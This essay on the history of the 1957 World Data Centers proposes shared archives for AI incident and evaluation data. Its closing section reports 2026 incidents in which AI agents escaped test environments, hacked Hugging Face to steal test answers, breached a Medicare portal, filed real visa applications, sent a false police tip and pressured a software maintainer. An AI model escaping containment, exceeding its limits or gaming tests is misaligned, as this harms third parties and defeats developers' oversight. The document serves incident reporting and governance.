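# Distributed archives with a free-exchange rule: the 1957 World Data Centers as a model for sharing AI incident and evaluation data

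## What was lost after the 1932–33 Polar Year, and which AI records are at issue

The organisers of the International Geophysical Year (IGY) created the World Data Centers in 1957 to archive its results. The IGY was a worldwide programme of coordinated geophysical measurement that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The United States ran one center, the Soviet Union ran another, and institutions in Western Europe, Asia and Australasia shared the third. Each center was meant to hold a full set of the measurements, open to scientists of every country.

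AI companies hold detailed records of how their systems go wrong and how they perform in tests, but outsiders, including competitors who could learn from these records, see only part of them. The 1957 World Data Centers are a possible model for sharing such material because they worked, to a degree, between parties with strong reasons for secrecy. Their organisers also wanted to avoid a repeat of what had happened to the data from the Second International Polar Year of 1932–33. Popular accounts of that episode are not very reliable, and the details matter for judging which problems a second copy of an archive can fix.

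### The Polar Year of 1932–33

Magnetic storms, auroras and weather systems cover areas far larger than one observer can watch, so a station's readings are much more useful alongside readings from other places at the same moment. Carl Weyprecht, an Austro-Hungarian naval officer, made this case in 1875, and it led to the First International Polar Year of 1882–83, in which 14 expeditions took simultaneous observations, most of them in the Arctic. But the first Polar Year largely failed to bring the readings together afterwards. Each nation published its own volumes, the governing commission dissolved itself in 1891 without summarising the results, and many of the data went unanalysed until the 1920s or later (Cutler and Krupnik 2017, in *Planning and Implementing IPY 2007–2008*).

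The Second Polar Year repeated the exercise on a larger scale. The International Meteorological Organization, which brought together the directors of national weather services, sponsored it, and Dan la Cour, the director of the Danish Meteorological Institute, chaired the commission in charge. Observations ran for 13 months from 1 August 1932, and 44 countries took part. *Temporary Commission on the Liquidation of the Second International Polar Year, 1932-33*, a 1950 notice by Fleming, gives the main subjects as weather, the Earth's magnetism, electric currents in the ground, atmospheric electricity and the aurora. Seyd's encyclopedia entry, *Second International Polar Year (1932-33)*, lists about a hundred stations each for the Soviet Union, Germany and the United States, and fewer elsewhere.

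V. Laursen, who later ran the office that wound up the Polar Year, recounted its history in 1982 in the Boletín OMM, the Spanish edition of the World Meteorological Organization's bulletin. The number of magnetic stations north of 60° latitude rose from seven to thirty. The project took place during the Depression and nearly did not go ahead. In 1931 la Cour fought off calls to postpone it indefinitely. A $40,000 gift from the Rockefeller Foundation then paid for magnetic and electrical instruments, some of which went to countries that could not easily buy their own.

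Each national service kept its own Polar Year observations and published them as it saw fit. The services published in eleven languages and had no common format. In May 1933 the commission agreed to set up a central bureau at la Cour's institute in Copenhagen to collect every document about the Polar Year, along with copies of all the magnetic and earth-current records. The Deutsche Seewarte, the German maritime observatory in Hamburg, took on the job of turning the weather observations into daily maps of the whole northern hemisphere. The magnetic records therefore existed both at their original observatories and on film in Copenhagen. The histories mention no copy of the unfinished weather maps outside Hamburg.

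### What the war did to the records

*Rockets, Radar, and Computers*, a history page that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published around its 2007 anniversary, says that much of the Polar Year data and many of the finished analyses were "lost forever" because of the war. It gives no source. James (2025) is more careful in *Data Crunching in the International Geophysical Year (1957-1958)*, where he distinguishes data that the war made temporarily inaccessible from data that disappeared altogether. But he also doesn't identify any of the "stacks" of data that he says disappeared.

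There is little evidence that records were destroyed. Cutler and Krupnik, citing a bibliography that Laursen compiled in 1951, write that parts of the Copenhagen archive were "reportedly lost" during the war, but they do not describe the missing parts. The only dated loss is from the Hamburg maps. Laursen recounts in the Boletín OMM that by the outbreak of war in 1939, the Seewarte had issued the maps for August 1932 to April 1933 and had printed but not distributed those for May and June. The maps for July and August were still in manuscript. After the war the surviving material went to London, where a British firm printed the maps up to 16 August 1933. The material for the last 15 days, about 4% of the Polar Year, was missing. The maps were compiled from observations sent in by weather services, which may well have kept their own copies.

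Much more of the material survived but stayed unfinished. Fleming, who presided over the commission that the meteorologists appointed to complete the work, described material "not fully compiled or discussed", unpublished manuscripts and others only partly written. He did not mention any destruction. His notice is only three pages long, so this does not prove that nothing was destroyed, but he was asking readers to come forward with analyses of the data, and large gaps in the holdings would have been relevant to them. The commission had about $7,000 left over from the original project, $12,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation, and a deadline of 31 December 1950. By then it had finished the maps, arranged for the publication of magnetic data from two South American stations, and produced a bibliography of some 2,000 publications. In 1982 the Copenhagen archive still contained about 800 reports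 and the microfilmed magnetic data. Some observational records from the period are now online in the US National Snow and Ice Data Center's collection *International Polar Year Historical Data and Literature, Version 1*.

The war was only one cause of delay. La Cour had estimated that securing the results would take five years. By September 1939, six years had passed without an international meeting to review them, and the map series was still incomplete. War then stopped the commission's work, and la Cour died in 1942. Korsmo's summary in *The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year* (2007) seems fair: archiving and publication suffered, and by the time they resumed, rockets could probe higher into the atmosphere than anything available in 1932.

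The best-documented case of an archive cut off from its users is from the First Polar Year. Its commission directed that 12 to 16 copies of every publication, along with copies of the observation records and manuscripts, go to the Central Physical Observatory in St Petersburg. The First World War and the revolution of 1917 isolated the depository, which stayed closed to foreign scientists until the 1990s. Having many copies did not preserve access, because they were all held in one city under one government.

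A plan to use two sites existed before the IGY. In September 1939 the international association for terrestrial magnetism, meeting in Washington, recommended that the results of all magnetic surveys on land and at sea go to two central offices, the Danish Meteorological Institute in Copenhagen and the Department of Terrestrial Magnetism of the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Araki, in *Establishment and Development of World Data Centers*, treats this as an early step towards the later system. The stated purpose was to make it easier to supply researchers with data. Protection against loss does not appear in the text that Araki quotes, although the plan would have left one set of results on each side of the Atlantic. The recommendation covered only magnetic surveys, and it came in the month that war broke out in Europe. Germany occupied Denmark the following April.

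By 1957, protecting the data had become an explicit aim. Both Araki and Korsmo give two reasons for the multiple data centers of the IGY: insurance against a catastrophe at any one of them, and easier access for researchers in different regions. A second copy would have guarded against the loss of the Hamburg material, and a second copy in another country would have guarded against the closure in St Petersburg. Extra copies don't help when a manuscript is never finished, which was the most common problem after 1933.

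### The International Geophysical Year and the Soviet entry

The IGY began as a proposal for a third polar year, made on 5 April 1950 at a dinner party that the physicist James Van Allen hosted in Silver Spring, Maryland, for the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman. Lloyd Berkner, an American specialist in radio and the upper atmosphere, suggested holding the next polar year after 25 years instead of 50, and Chapman observed that 1957–58 would coincide with a peak in solar activity. The International Council of Scientific Unions, the umbrella body for international scientific associations, took up the idea and in 1952 set up a committee, known by its French initials as CSAGI, to run the project. Chapman was its president and Berkner its vice-president. The programme soon grew to cover the whole globe and was renamed the International Geophysical Year.

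In *El Año Geofísico Internacional 1957/58*, Marcel Nicolet, the Belgian secretary general of CSAGI, lists Laursen among the committee's first members. Laursen, who also took responsibility for the geomagnetism programme, had worked from 1948 to 1950 to complete the unfinished business of the Polar Year. So at least one person on the committee knew at first hand what state the Polar Year records were in.

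Cold War rivalry affected the project from the start, giving each side reasons to want the other's data and to withhold its own. Berkner was executive secretary of the US Research and Development Board, which coordinated military research, and Korsmo shows that the board's panels had studied every topic of the IGY five to ten years earlier. The navy wanted data for operating in sea ice, and the armed services wanted radio links that auroras and magnetic storms would not disrupt. *A benchmark for the environment* (Goossen, 2020) argues that security concerns led American strategists to seek worldwide help in studying the Earth's physical environment. All thirteen IGY disciplines had direct military implications, according to a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, and many geophysical measurements were still classified when planning began.

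The Soviet Union was slow to join. Bulkeley (2008), in *Aspects of the Soviet IGY*, reconstructs the decision from Russian archives. The first invitation that he can verify went to the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 8 September 1952, more than two years after the dinner in Maryland, and three more followed in 1953. Officials at the Academy seem to have been unwilling to take a position while Stalin was alive. Stalin died in March 1953, and a year later, on 4 March 1954, the Academy's president told Chapman that it was likely to take part. (Korsmo dates the invitation to 1953, with a wait of 18 months for a positive reply. Bulkeley's dates are also 18 months apart and rest on the letters themselves, so they are probably the better ones.)

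The Soviet entry was rather disorganised. When the CSAGI assembly opened in Rome on 30 September 1954, the Soviet scientists had no accreditation and were visiting volcanological institutes in southern Italy. They arrived for the closing session, where Vladimir Belousov announced that the Academy hoped to participate in every part of the programme. The Soviet Union went on to run 223 of the 2,456 stations, second only to the 558 of the United States. It had missed four years of planning but joined in time for the decisions about data, because the organisers did not settle the locations of the World Data Centers until April 1957, three months before observations began.

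### The AI records

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few of them, and they compete for the same customers and researchers.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. Suppose a firm tells an AI agent (a model that can run commands on a computer by itself) to clear out a test database, and the agent also deletes the live customer database, which it was told to leave alone. This is an incident even if a backup saves the data, because the agent exceeded its limits. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. For example, an engineer at the same firm might discover that the agent was mistakenly given a working password for the customer database a week ago, and cancel the password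 before the agent uses it.

An evaluation result is the outcome of a test of a model's abilities or behaviour, together with the test conditions. For example, a result might be that a given version of a model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises, with five attempts at each and no internet access. The conditions are part of the result because the same model could score differently with a different number of attempts. A transcript is the step-by-step record of what a model received, wrote and did during a run. For one of the 40 exercises, it would contain the instructions, every command the model issued, the computer's responses and the final answer.

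These records can be lost in the same ways as the polar data. A developer may delete old transcripts to save storage, or go out of business. It may let outside researchers see its test results and later stop. A result may also remain in an internal document that nobody prepares for release, as happened to many of the 1932–33 observations.

The motives for withholding AI records are different, however. The Soviet and American governments had secrets to protect, but a reading of the magnetic field did not reflect badly on the observatory that took it. An AI incident report describes a failure of the depositor's own product, and it might drive away customers or serve as evidence in a lawsuit. Transcripts can contain customers' private information or show competitors how a product works.

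No published proposal appears to have applied the World Data Center design to AI data. The comparison here uses two features of the 1957 system. The first is duplication, meaning that several separately managed archives hold the same records, and the second is a free-exchange rule that lets qualified users in every participating country obtain the data without charge or for the cost of copying. The question is whether archives with both features could hold incident reports and evaluation results from frontier developers, which compete with one another and would often prefer to keep such records to themselves.

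## How the World Data Centers worked and how far the exchange held

### The 1955 resolution

CSAGI adopted the free-exchange rule in Brussels in September 1955, at the last of its three planning assemblies. The International Scientific Radio Union's newsletter, URSI *Bulletin N° 95* (1956), reprints the resolution. Under it, all observational data "to be exchanged in accordance with the I.G.Y. program" were to be available to scientists and scientific institutions in every country. CSAGI would designate "World Archives" to assemble the data on each subject and supply copies, charging the cost of reproduction if necessary.

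The opening words limited the rule considerably. Each country took part in the IGY through a national committee, which planned its measurements in consultation with CSAGI, and the rule covered only the data that the programme marked for exchange. A navy that measured the depth of the sea for its submarines did not have to share the soundings unless its national committee had offered them as IGY data. But the rule set no conditions on who could use the exchanged data, so scientists could ask for copies even if their country had contributed nothing.

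Vladimir Belousov, the Soviet geophysicist who had announced his country's entry in Rome a year earlier, may have contributed to this breadth. Bulkeley writes that Belousov intervened at the Brussels assembly and ensured that all scientists would have access. The evidence is an intelligence report on Belousov from about mid-1957, unsigned but with American spellings, in the Australian national archives. Bulkeley considers it well informed, but it is a single report written two years after the event, and CSAGI's published resolutions do not record who proposed them. The American committee for the IGY was already counting on free exchange at its first meeting in March 1953, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Activities of the U. S. National Committee and Its Subcommittees*, so the idea did not originate with the Soviets.

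The Brussels assembly also moved towards several archives for the same data. An earlier plan was to have a single world center for auroras. The delegates replaced it with a maximum of four, including one in the Soviet Union and one in the United States, and left CSAGI to choose the others from the applicants.

### Setting up the centers

CSAGI invited national academies of science to set up centers for one or more disciplines and run them at their own expense, according to a history by WDC Kyoto, one of the Japanese centers. A host had to follow CSAGI's principles, archive the specified data and serve scientists "for the indefinite future".

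Many academies offered to host centers, and CSAGI generally recognised three for each discipline. The American and Soviet academies both offered to cover every discipline, and their centers became WDC-A and WDC-B. Other countries offered to cover particular disciplines, and their centers became WDC-C. Some disciplines had two WDC-C centers, one in Western Europe (C1) and one in Asia or Australasia (C2), which gave them four centers in total. These included geomagnetism and research on the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere that reflects radio waves. Oceanography had only two centers, in the United States and the Soviet Union.

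WDC-A and WDC-B were each a group of archives. The American center, WDC-A, had eleven subcenters. The Soviet center, WDC-B, had two sections, with eight disciplines at the Academy's Institute for Aeroclimatology and five at its institute for geomagnetism outside Moscow. The online magazine EOmag puts the original worldwide total at 27 centers, in government and academic institutions.

National committees also needed to know what data to send. CSAGI drew up specifications for each discipline and published them in a guide, but it settled the details late. In February 1957 a regional conference for the western Pacific urged CSAGI to speed up its work on the criteria for exchanging ionospheric data. Thirty delegates met from 1 to 4 April in Uccle, a suburb of Brussels, to settle the remaining details. They discussed the functions and responsibilities of the centers and proposed a committee to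 coordinate them. URSI (1957) reported afterwards that these recommendations still needed the approval of CSAGI's bureau, and that the first issue of the guide was due on about 7 June, less than a month before observations began.

Archibald Day, the British coordinator of the IGY, worked from an office in Uccle. He monitored how data flowed from the stations to the centers and how the center that first received them copied them to the others in the same discipline. A national committee could therefore send one copy of its records to one center and, in principle, have them appear in three or four places.

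Observers' visual reports of auroras went through an extra stage. They went first to an area center, which transferred them to punched cards and helped map the auroras, and then to the world centers. A researcher who wanted to compare auroras over Canada and Siberia on the same night could then write to one world center instead of every observatory.

The data arrived slowly at first. By the end of 1959 enough had come in to show that the system worked, and in 1960 the successor committee for international geophysics recommended keeping it indefinitely.

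### The ten principles and their dates

The clearest statement of the operating rules came long after the IGY, in the *Guide to the World Data Center System* (1996) from the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU). The *Guide* sets out ten principles and describes them as "essentially unchanged" since the centers began, but it also reprints the 1987 rules, which are noticeably different. The table compares the 1996 principles with the 1987 rules and the arrangements of the 1950s.

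| | Principle in 1996 | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The centers serve the international scientific community, with support from national organisations. | National academies ran the centers on this basis during the IGY. |
| 2 | The host pays, on a long-term basis. If a center closes, its data must go to another. | Host funding dates from the IGY. The 1987 rules only invited a closing center to make its holdings available to another. |
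| 3 | The centers accept data according to the plans of ICSU's programmes, as far as their money allows, and store them safely. | CSAGI specified the data for each IGY discipline. |
| 4 | The centers publish catalogues of their holdings or otherwise make this information available. | CSAGI promised a guide to the availability of IGY data in 1955. |
| 5 | The centers exchange data with one another as mutually agreed, without charge where possible. | Copying between centers dates from the IGY. The 1987 rules called for exchange on a "reciprocal" basis. |
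| 6 | The centers hold no confidential or classified data. | There is no such ban in the 1955 resolution or the 1987 rules. |
| 7 | Those who produced the data may have privileged use of them for an agreed period, up to two years after the center acquires them. | There is no such period in the 1955 resolution or the 1987 rules. |
| 8 | Scientists in any country receive data free, in exchange for other data, or for no more than the cost of copying and sending. | The 1955 resolution opened the data to all countries and allowed a charge for reproduction. |
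| 9 | Any scientist may visit a center and work with its holdings. | The 1987 rules required this. The 1955 resolution did not mention visits. |
| 10 | The centers report to ICSU's panel on request. | The panel took over coordination in 1968. During the IGY, the coordinator in Brussels monitored the centers. |

Host funding, duplicate copies, access for all countries and copying at cost therefore date from the IGY. The ban on classified data may be a later addition to the text, but it probably changed little in practice. Classified measurements would not have been on the list of data for exchange, and a center that had to supply its holdings to scientists in any country could not have kept them secret.

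There is no good evidence that Cold War governments ever agreed to the two-year period of privileged use. Korsmo (2010), in *The Origins and Principles of the World Data Center System*, finds that the designers of the IGY wanted full and open access while respecting the right of individual investigators to publish their results. But the 1987 rules required that data in a center be "completely accessible", with no exception for recent material, which suggests that ICSU introduced the two-year limit after 1987. One likely reason is the growth of spacecraft data. ICSU notes that scientists whose instruments flew on a spacecraft often had the right to use the results first. An AI archive could still copy the two-year limit.

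The 1996 principles also let a center supply data free to a scientist who offers other data in return. The 1987 rules let a center waive its copying charge for contributors. These rewards are small, since the charge covered only copying and handling, but they are the only incentives to deposit data in either set of rules. Neither set penalizes a country that withholds its data.

### What reached the centers

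WDC-B was not yet operating at the end of 1957, six months into the IGY. Bulkeley shows from an internal Soviet report that about 50 Soviet stations had missed their completion date and that 18 Arctic stations were still not recording 38 types of data. According to the report, the government was to blame because it had not honoured a financial pledge. By the spring of 1958 the leaders of the Soviet programme thought they had lost so much data to late starts that only another year of observations could justify the expense. China's academy of sciences had left the IGY two days before it opened. Some gaps in the archives therefore existed because nobody had made the measurements, or because they were made outside the programme, and a better exchange rule would not have filled them.

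Other gaps were deliberate. On 10 March 1958 the Soviet committee's working group on oceanography met in Moscow and asked whether foreign scientists would have access to everything at WDC-B or only to the data from IGY projects. Soviet ships were also making what the group called "internal observations" under the current Five-Year Plan. The group saw the value of collecting all the country's oceanographic data in one place, but did not want to send the internal observations abroad. The difficulty arose partly because officials had been calling the whole national programme "IGY", although much of it was not officially part of the international programme. The group decided to keep both kinds of data at WDC-B, but to separate them strictly and handle them differently.

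This did not break the 1955 resolution, which applied only to data for exchange, but it let Soviet officials choose which of their oceanographic measurements foreigners would see by choosing which ones to label as IGY data. American data could also fall outside the exchange. By 1996, many American centers shared premises with national data centers, and ICSU noted that other World Data Centers had no right to free or cheap copies of the data in such national centers. Unlike the Soviet measurements left out of the IGY, however, the national data were generally available to foreign scientists, subject to certain rules.

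The best evidence that the Soviet Union mostly kept its side of the agreement is P. Hart's May 1959 survey of the flow of Soviet data to WDC-A, made for the American committee. Bulkeley reports that Hart rated the flow "considerable" and "very good", and above the world average in several disciplines. This is fairly convincing, because the committee had little reason to flatter its rival. Data on auroras and glaciers were "weak", and the flow of rocket and satellite data was still unsatisfactory. The delays at the Arctic stations may explain part of the weakness in auroras, which are most frequent at high latitudes.

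The flow of data to Moscow disappointed the Soviet scientists. National committees could choose whether to send their data there as well as to the Western centers, and only a limited number outside the Eastern bloc did. Scientists did not have to send any center the papers they later wrote from IGY data, and fewer of these reached Moscow than the center had hoped. A WDC-B report on its work up to 1975 showed that in many categories, fewer than half of the committees in the IGY had sent it data for 1957–1959.

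It is hard to know how serious this was. Bulkeley counts 65 national committees, and many of them would have had no stations in a given discipline. The American, Soviet and British committees together ran 37% of the stations, so a center could have lacked data from most committees and still have held a large share of the measurements. Moscow was also supposed to receive copies of any data that had gone only to the West. But the Soviet scientists would have had less to complain about if the copying had been complete. The figures cover only Moscow's holdings, but they suggest that the centers fell short of the full duplicate sets in the original plan.

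### The satellite dispute

Magnetic observatories were expected to send in their readings, but the rule for rocket and satellite data was weaker from the start. The Brussels assembly of 1955 recommended a World Information Center that would act as a directory for these experiments, and it accepted an American offer to set one up. Within a week of each launch, the agency responsible was to report to its national committee with an estimate of the scientific results. It was then to publish the final results in journals as promptly as possible. The agency would keep the original data and did not have to send copies, but it was to register the data with the information center and let other interested agencies examine them on request.

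No country had yet launched a satellite. The United States had announced in July 1955 that it would launch one for the IGY, and a few days later the Soviet scientist Leonid Sedov said his country could be expected to do so fairly soon. The two Soviet observers in the Brussels working group on rockets and satellites did not speak.

One reason for their silence was that the Soviet IGY committee did not control the satellite project, so the people who negotiated the exchange of satellite data did not hold the data. The rocket engineer Sergei Korolyov was in charge of the launch vehicle, and Mstislav Keldysh, a senior scientist in the missile programme, led the experiments. Neither worked through the committee. At the end of 1956 the committee made one of its members responsible for rockets and satellites, but Bulkeley found no trace of any activity by the working group this member supposedly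 convened. As late as January 1958, after two Sputniks had flown, the committee's president, Ivan Bardin, signed a version of the Soviet IGY programme that did not mention rockets or satellites.

In September 1956, at a CSAGI assembly in Barcelona, Bardin announced that there would be a Soviet satellite for the IGY but gave no details. The Americans proposed that all IGY satellites transmit on the radio frequency they had chosen for their own. Bardin's small delegation, which had trouble with the language, did not object. In June 1957 Belousov brought an outline of the Soviet programme to Brussels. Richard Porter, who chaired the American satellite panel, listed on his copy twelve subjects the Americans had covered and the Soviets had not, including launch sites, tracking systems and instruments.

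The two sides met again in Washington on 30 September 1957, at a conference the Soviet side had proposed several months earlier. There the Americans learned that the Soviet satellite would transmit on two frequencies unrelated to theirs, so their tracking equipment would not be suitable. They were annoyed, but Bardin had sent the frequencies to Berkner, the vice-president of CSAGI, in a letter of 16 August. The letter reached Washington, but nobody passed its contents to the satellite panel, and the reason remains unknown. A Soviet radio magazine had also published details of the planned signals during the summer, but Western observers of the Soviet Union had not noticed. The conference failed to settle all the procedures for the IGY's manual on rockets and satellites. Sputnik 1 went into orbit on 4 October, as the conference ended, and Western scientists hurried to supplement their equipment.

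Day went to Moscow in January 1958 to resolve the remaining questions for the guide to the data centers. The Soviet negotiators presented their own revisions and were willing to discuss them, but then sent another version, which they said "we shall stick to". Day accepted what he called "the two programme principle", which in practice meant that the two countries would agree to differ, but he was still working on amendments in April. A working group tried again at the CSAGI assembly in Moscow that summer, but its American chairman, Homer Newell, reported that it had not reached complete agreement. CSAGI published the final text in 1959 with the disagreement unresolved.

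The negotiators never settled what should happen to raw recordings of satellite signals. A satellite sends its measurements by radio, and a station can record them only while the satellite is within range, so the country that launched it depends on stations abroad for much of the orbit. The negotiators did not agree, for example, on whether an observatory in Australia that recorded a Soviet satellite's signals should send the raw recording to the Soviet committee, or how soon. The Soviet Union needed foreign recordings more than the United States did, especially from the southern hemisphere, where it had fewer opportunities to make its own.

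Access to data could affect who made a discovery. James Van Allen's group in the United States was the first to identify the radiation belts, zones of charged particles held in place by the Earth's magnetic field. In what Bulkeley describes as a carefully stated opinion, Van Allen maintained that the American advantage in access to recordings did not explain why his group was first. That the question arose shows why a scientist might hesitate to give a rival raw data before finishing the analysis.

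In 1960 WDC-B issued a tally of everything it had sent and received between July 1957 and 1 March 1960. The center's official responsibilities included rocket and satellite data, but the tally listed none. Bulkeley calls the report "astonishing". The center had clearly not become a channel for exchanging these data, and the American survey of May 1959 points to the same conclusion. The tally does not prove that the two countries shared no satellite results, since scientists could publish in journals and the 1955 recommendations had told the agencies to keep their original data.

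Refusal to share was only one cause of the dispute. The Soviet committee also had no authority over the satellite project, the American committee mislaid a letter, and the two countries had different needs for foreign recordings. The underlying problem was the military origin of the rockets. Unlike a weather station's temperature readings, which revealed little about how the thermometer worked, a full account of a satellite's launch and tracking could reveal a good deal about a missile.

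### Open science or managed barter

Many accounts by scientists present the centers as a success for open science. Clark, Minster and Kihn (2008), in *The Electronic Geophysical Year (eGY) and the World Data Center System*, write that over 50 years the centers were very successful in meeting the needs of ICSU's programmes. David Clark, a visiting scientist at the US National Geophysical Data Center, went further in an interview reproduced by EOmag, saying that the exchange "transcended politics". Korsmo's archival research supports part of this view, because it shows that the designers intended full and open access. But the satellite dispute shows that their intentions were not always enough to achieve it.

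The historian Aronova, in *Doing Things with Data*, gives politics a much larger role. After the Second World War, the secrecy around nuclear weapons extended to geophysics and made its data valuable. On this account, the data became an "exchange currency" held mostly by the United States and the Soviet Union, which traded it through the World Data Centers. The centers' main job was to accumulate more of this data by copying and microfilming on an enormous scale.

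According to a longer summary of the argument from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, the flow of data to the centers needed constant negotiation and supervision, although the official guides assumed that data would flow once governments had declared them open. Scientists had to persuade their governments that some data were safe to give to an enemy, which they did partly by separating basic measurements from finished products such as reports. Staff on both sides then counted the pieces of data they received and sent. The managers of the Soviet center took every opportunity to tell their patrons that the Soviet Union was getting more than it gave. The summary compares this inequality to a pump, because the prospect of a favourable balance was the reason to keep sending data.

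The United States and the Soviet Union could both receive more records than they sent because there were more than sixty other participants, and a center that copied a record kept the original. In a trade between only two parties, they cannot both receive more items than they send. Suppose every station had produced the same amount of data and every center had received a full set. The Soviet Union, with 223 of the 2,456 stations, would have received about ten records for each one it supplied, and the United States, with 558, would have received about 3.4. Both sides could truthfully have told their governments that they were ahead. The real flows were much less regular, but the calculation shows that an unequal exchange did not need a loser. The comparison with currency fails here, since money is gone once its owner has spent it.

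The argument warrants caution. The Soviet managers' claims are better evidence of how they defended the exchange than of why the Soviet state permitted it, because people who want funding naturally stress what their sponsors get in return. Soviet scientists were also disappointed by how little some foreign committees sent to Moscow. That seems at odds with a Soviet advantage, although both could be true if the scientists had expected even more. Barter alone would also not explain why scientists from countries that had contributed nothing could ask for copies.

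Open science alone does not explain the record either, since the Moscow oceanographers sorted their data into two collections and the Soviet and American committees spent two years failing to agree about satellites. It seems most plausible that governments and national committees bargained over which data to include, and that the centers then offered those data on fairly open terms. Bulkeley documents many gaps in what arrived in Moscow but reports no case of a center refusing to supply material it held under the IGY rules.

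Bargaining was easiest where there were many suppliers and each had only a small part of the data. A country that shared its magnetic readings got the rest of the world's in return, and its own were of limited use without them. Satellite data had only two suppliers during the IGY. Each could learn a lot from its own instruments, and a disclosure might help the other side's missile programme. Frontier AI developers are closer to the satellite case, because they are few and each can learn a good deal from its own incident reports and test results. But they still have some reason to want each other's records, because a failure that one developer has already seen may soon happen to another.

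## Taking stock: who holds AI incident and evaluation data now

The IGY's organisers knew roughly what data their archives would receive, because the national committees had planned their measurements with CSAGI. AI incidents are unplanned, and developers sometimes discover them weeks or months late. As of July 2025, there was also no agreed definition to sort them by, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

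Outsiders see parts of developers' records through reporting laws, voluntary disclosures, public databases and published test results. The 2026 incidents are a good test of these channels because several became public in quick succession and by different routes.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing their hacking abilities in an isolated environment, with some safeguards turned off, when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call it the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public. Hugging Face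 probably holds the evidence of the intrusion, and OpenAI the agents' transcripts.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies soon said that their models had also escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Many researchers at these companies thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer. According to Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, nobody had previously discovered or disclosed the cases that companies reported after OpenAI's. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted other companies to look for the same failure, and prompting such searches would be a large part of a shared archive's purpose.

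Some of the people affected waited much longer for an explanation. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

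Anthropic made its own disclosures in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. It also disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which the company did not detect until late September.

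Another incident occurred in July during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for the British government. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It published an account in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic published a separate assessment the same month.

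*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published on 18 September 2026 by the AI governance think tank GovAI, concludes that the public learned of that summer's incidents from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting. This is good evidence that the laws do little to inform the public, but weaker evidence that they produced no reports, because officials keep the reports confidential. OpenAI did notify the European authorities about the Hugging Face breach.

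### State laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Members of the public may also report. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

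- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a specified type, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
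- The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report can be very short. It includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

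The Hugging Face breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, so it could only have qualified as deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined the conditions for deception and found it uncertain whether the breach met any of them. The agents had tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, since the breach was far from an event that kills dozens of people. California officials later concluded that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

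Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception, or greater risk to the public, until someone investigates it. A report is supposed to start that investigation, but SB 53 requires developers to know the answer before they report. The objection seems right, and it matters for an archive too. An archive that accepted only legally reportable incidents would have no record of the best-known AI incident of 2026.

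The reports that California receives are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first consider the risk to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) reports that these recipients may also get redacted versions. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information. The law gives other developers no access to individual reports, so they could learn at most what the yearly report includes.

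New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, brought some key definitions into line with California's. Arnold and Llerena find that the New York and California laws and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define a critical safety incident identically.

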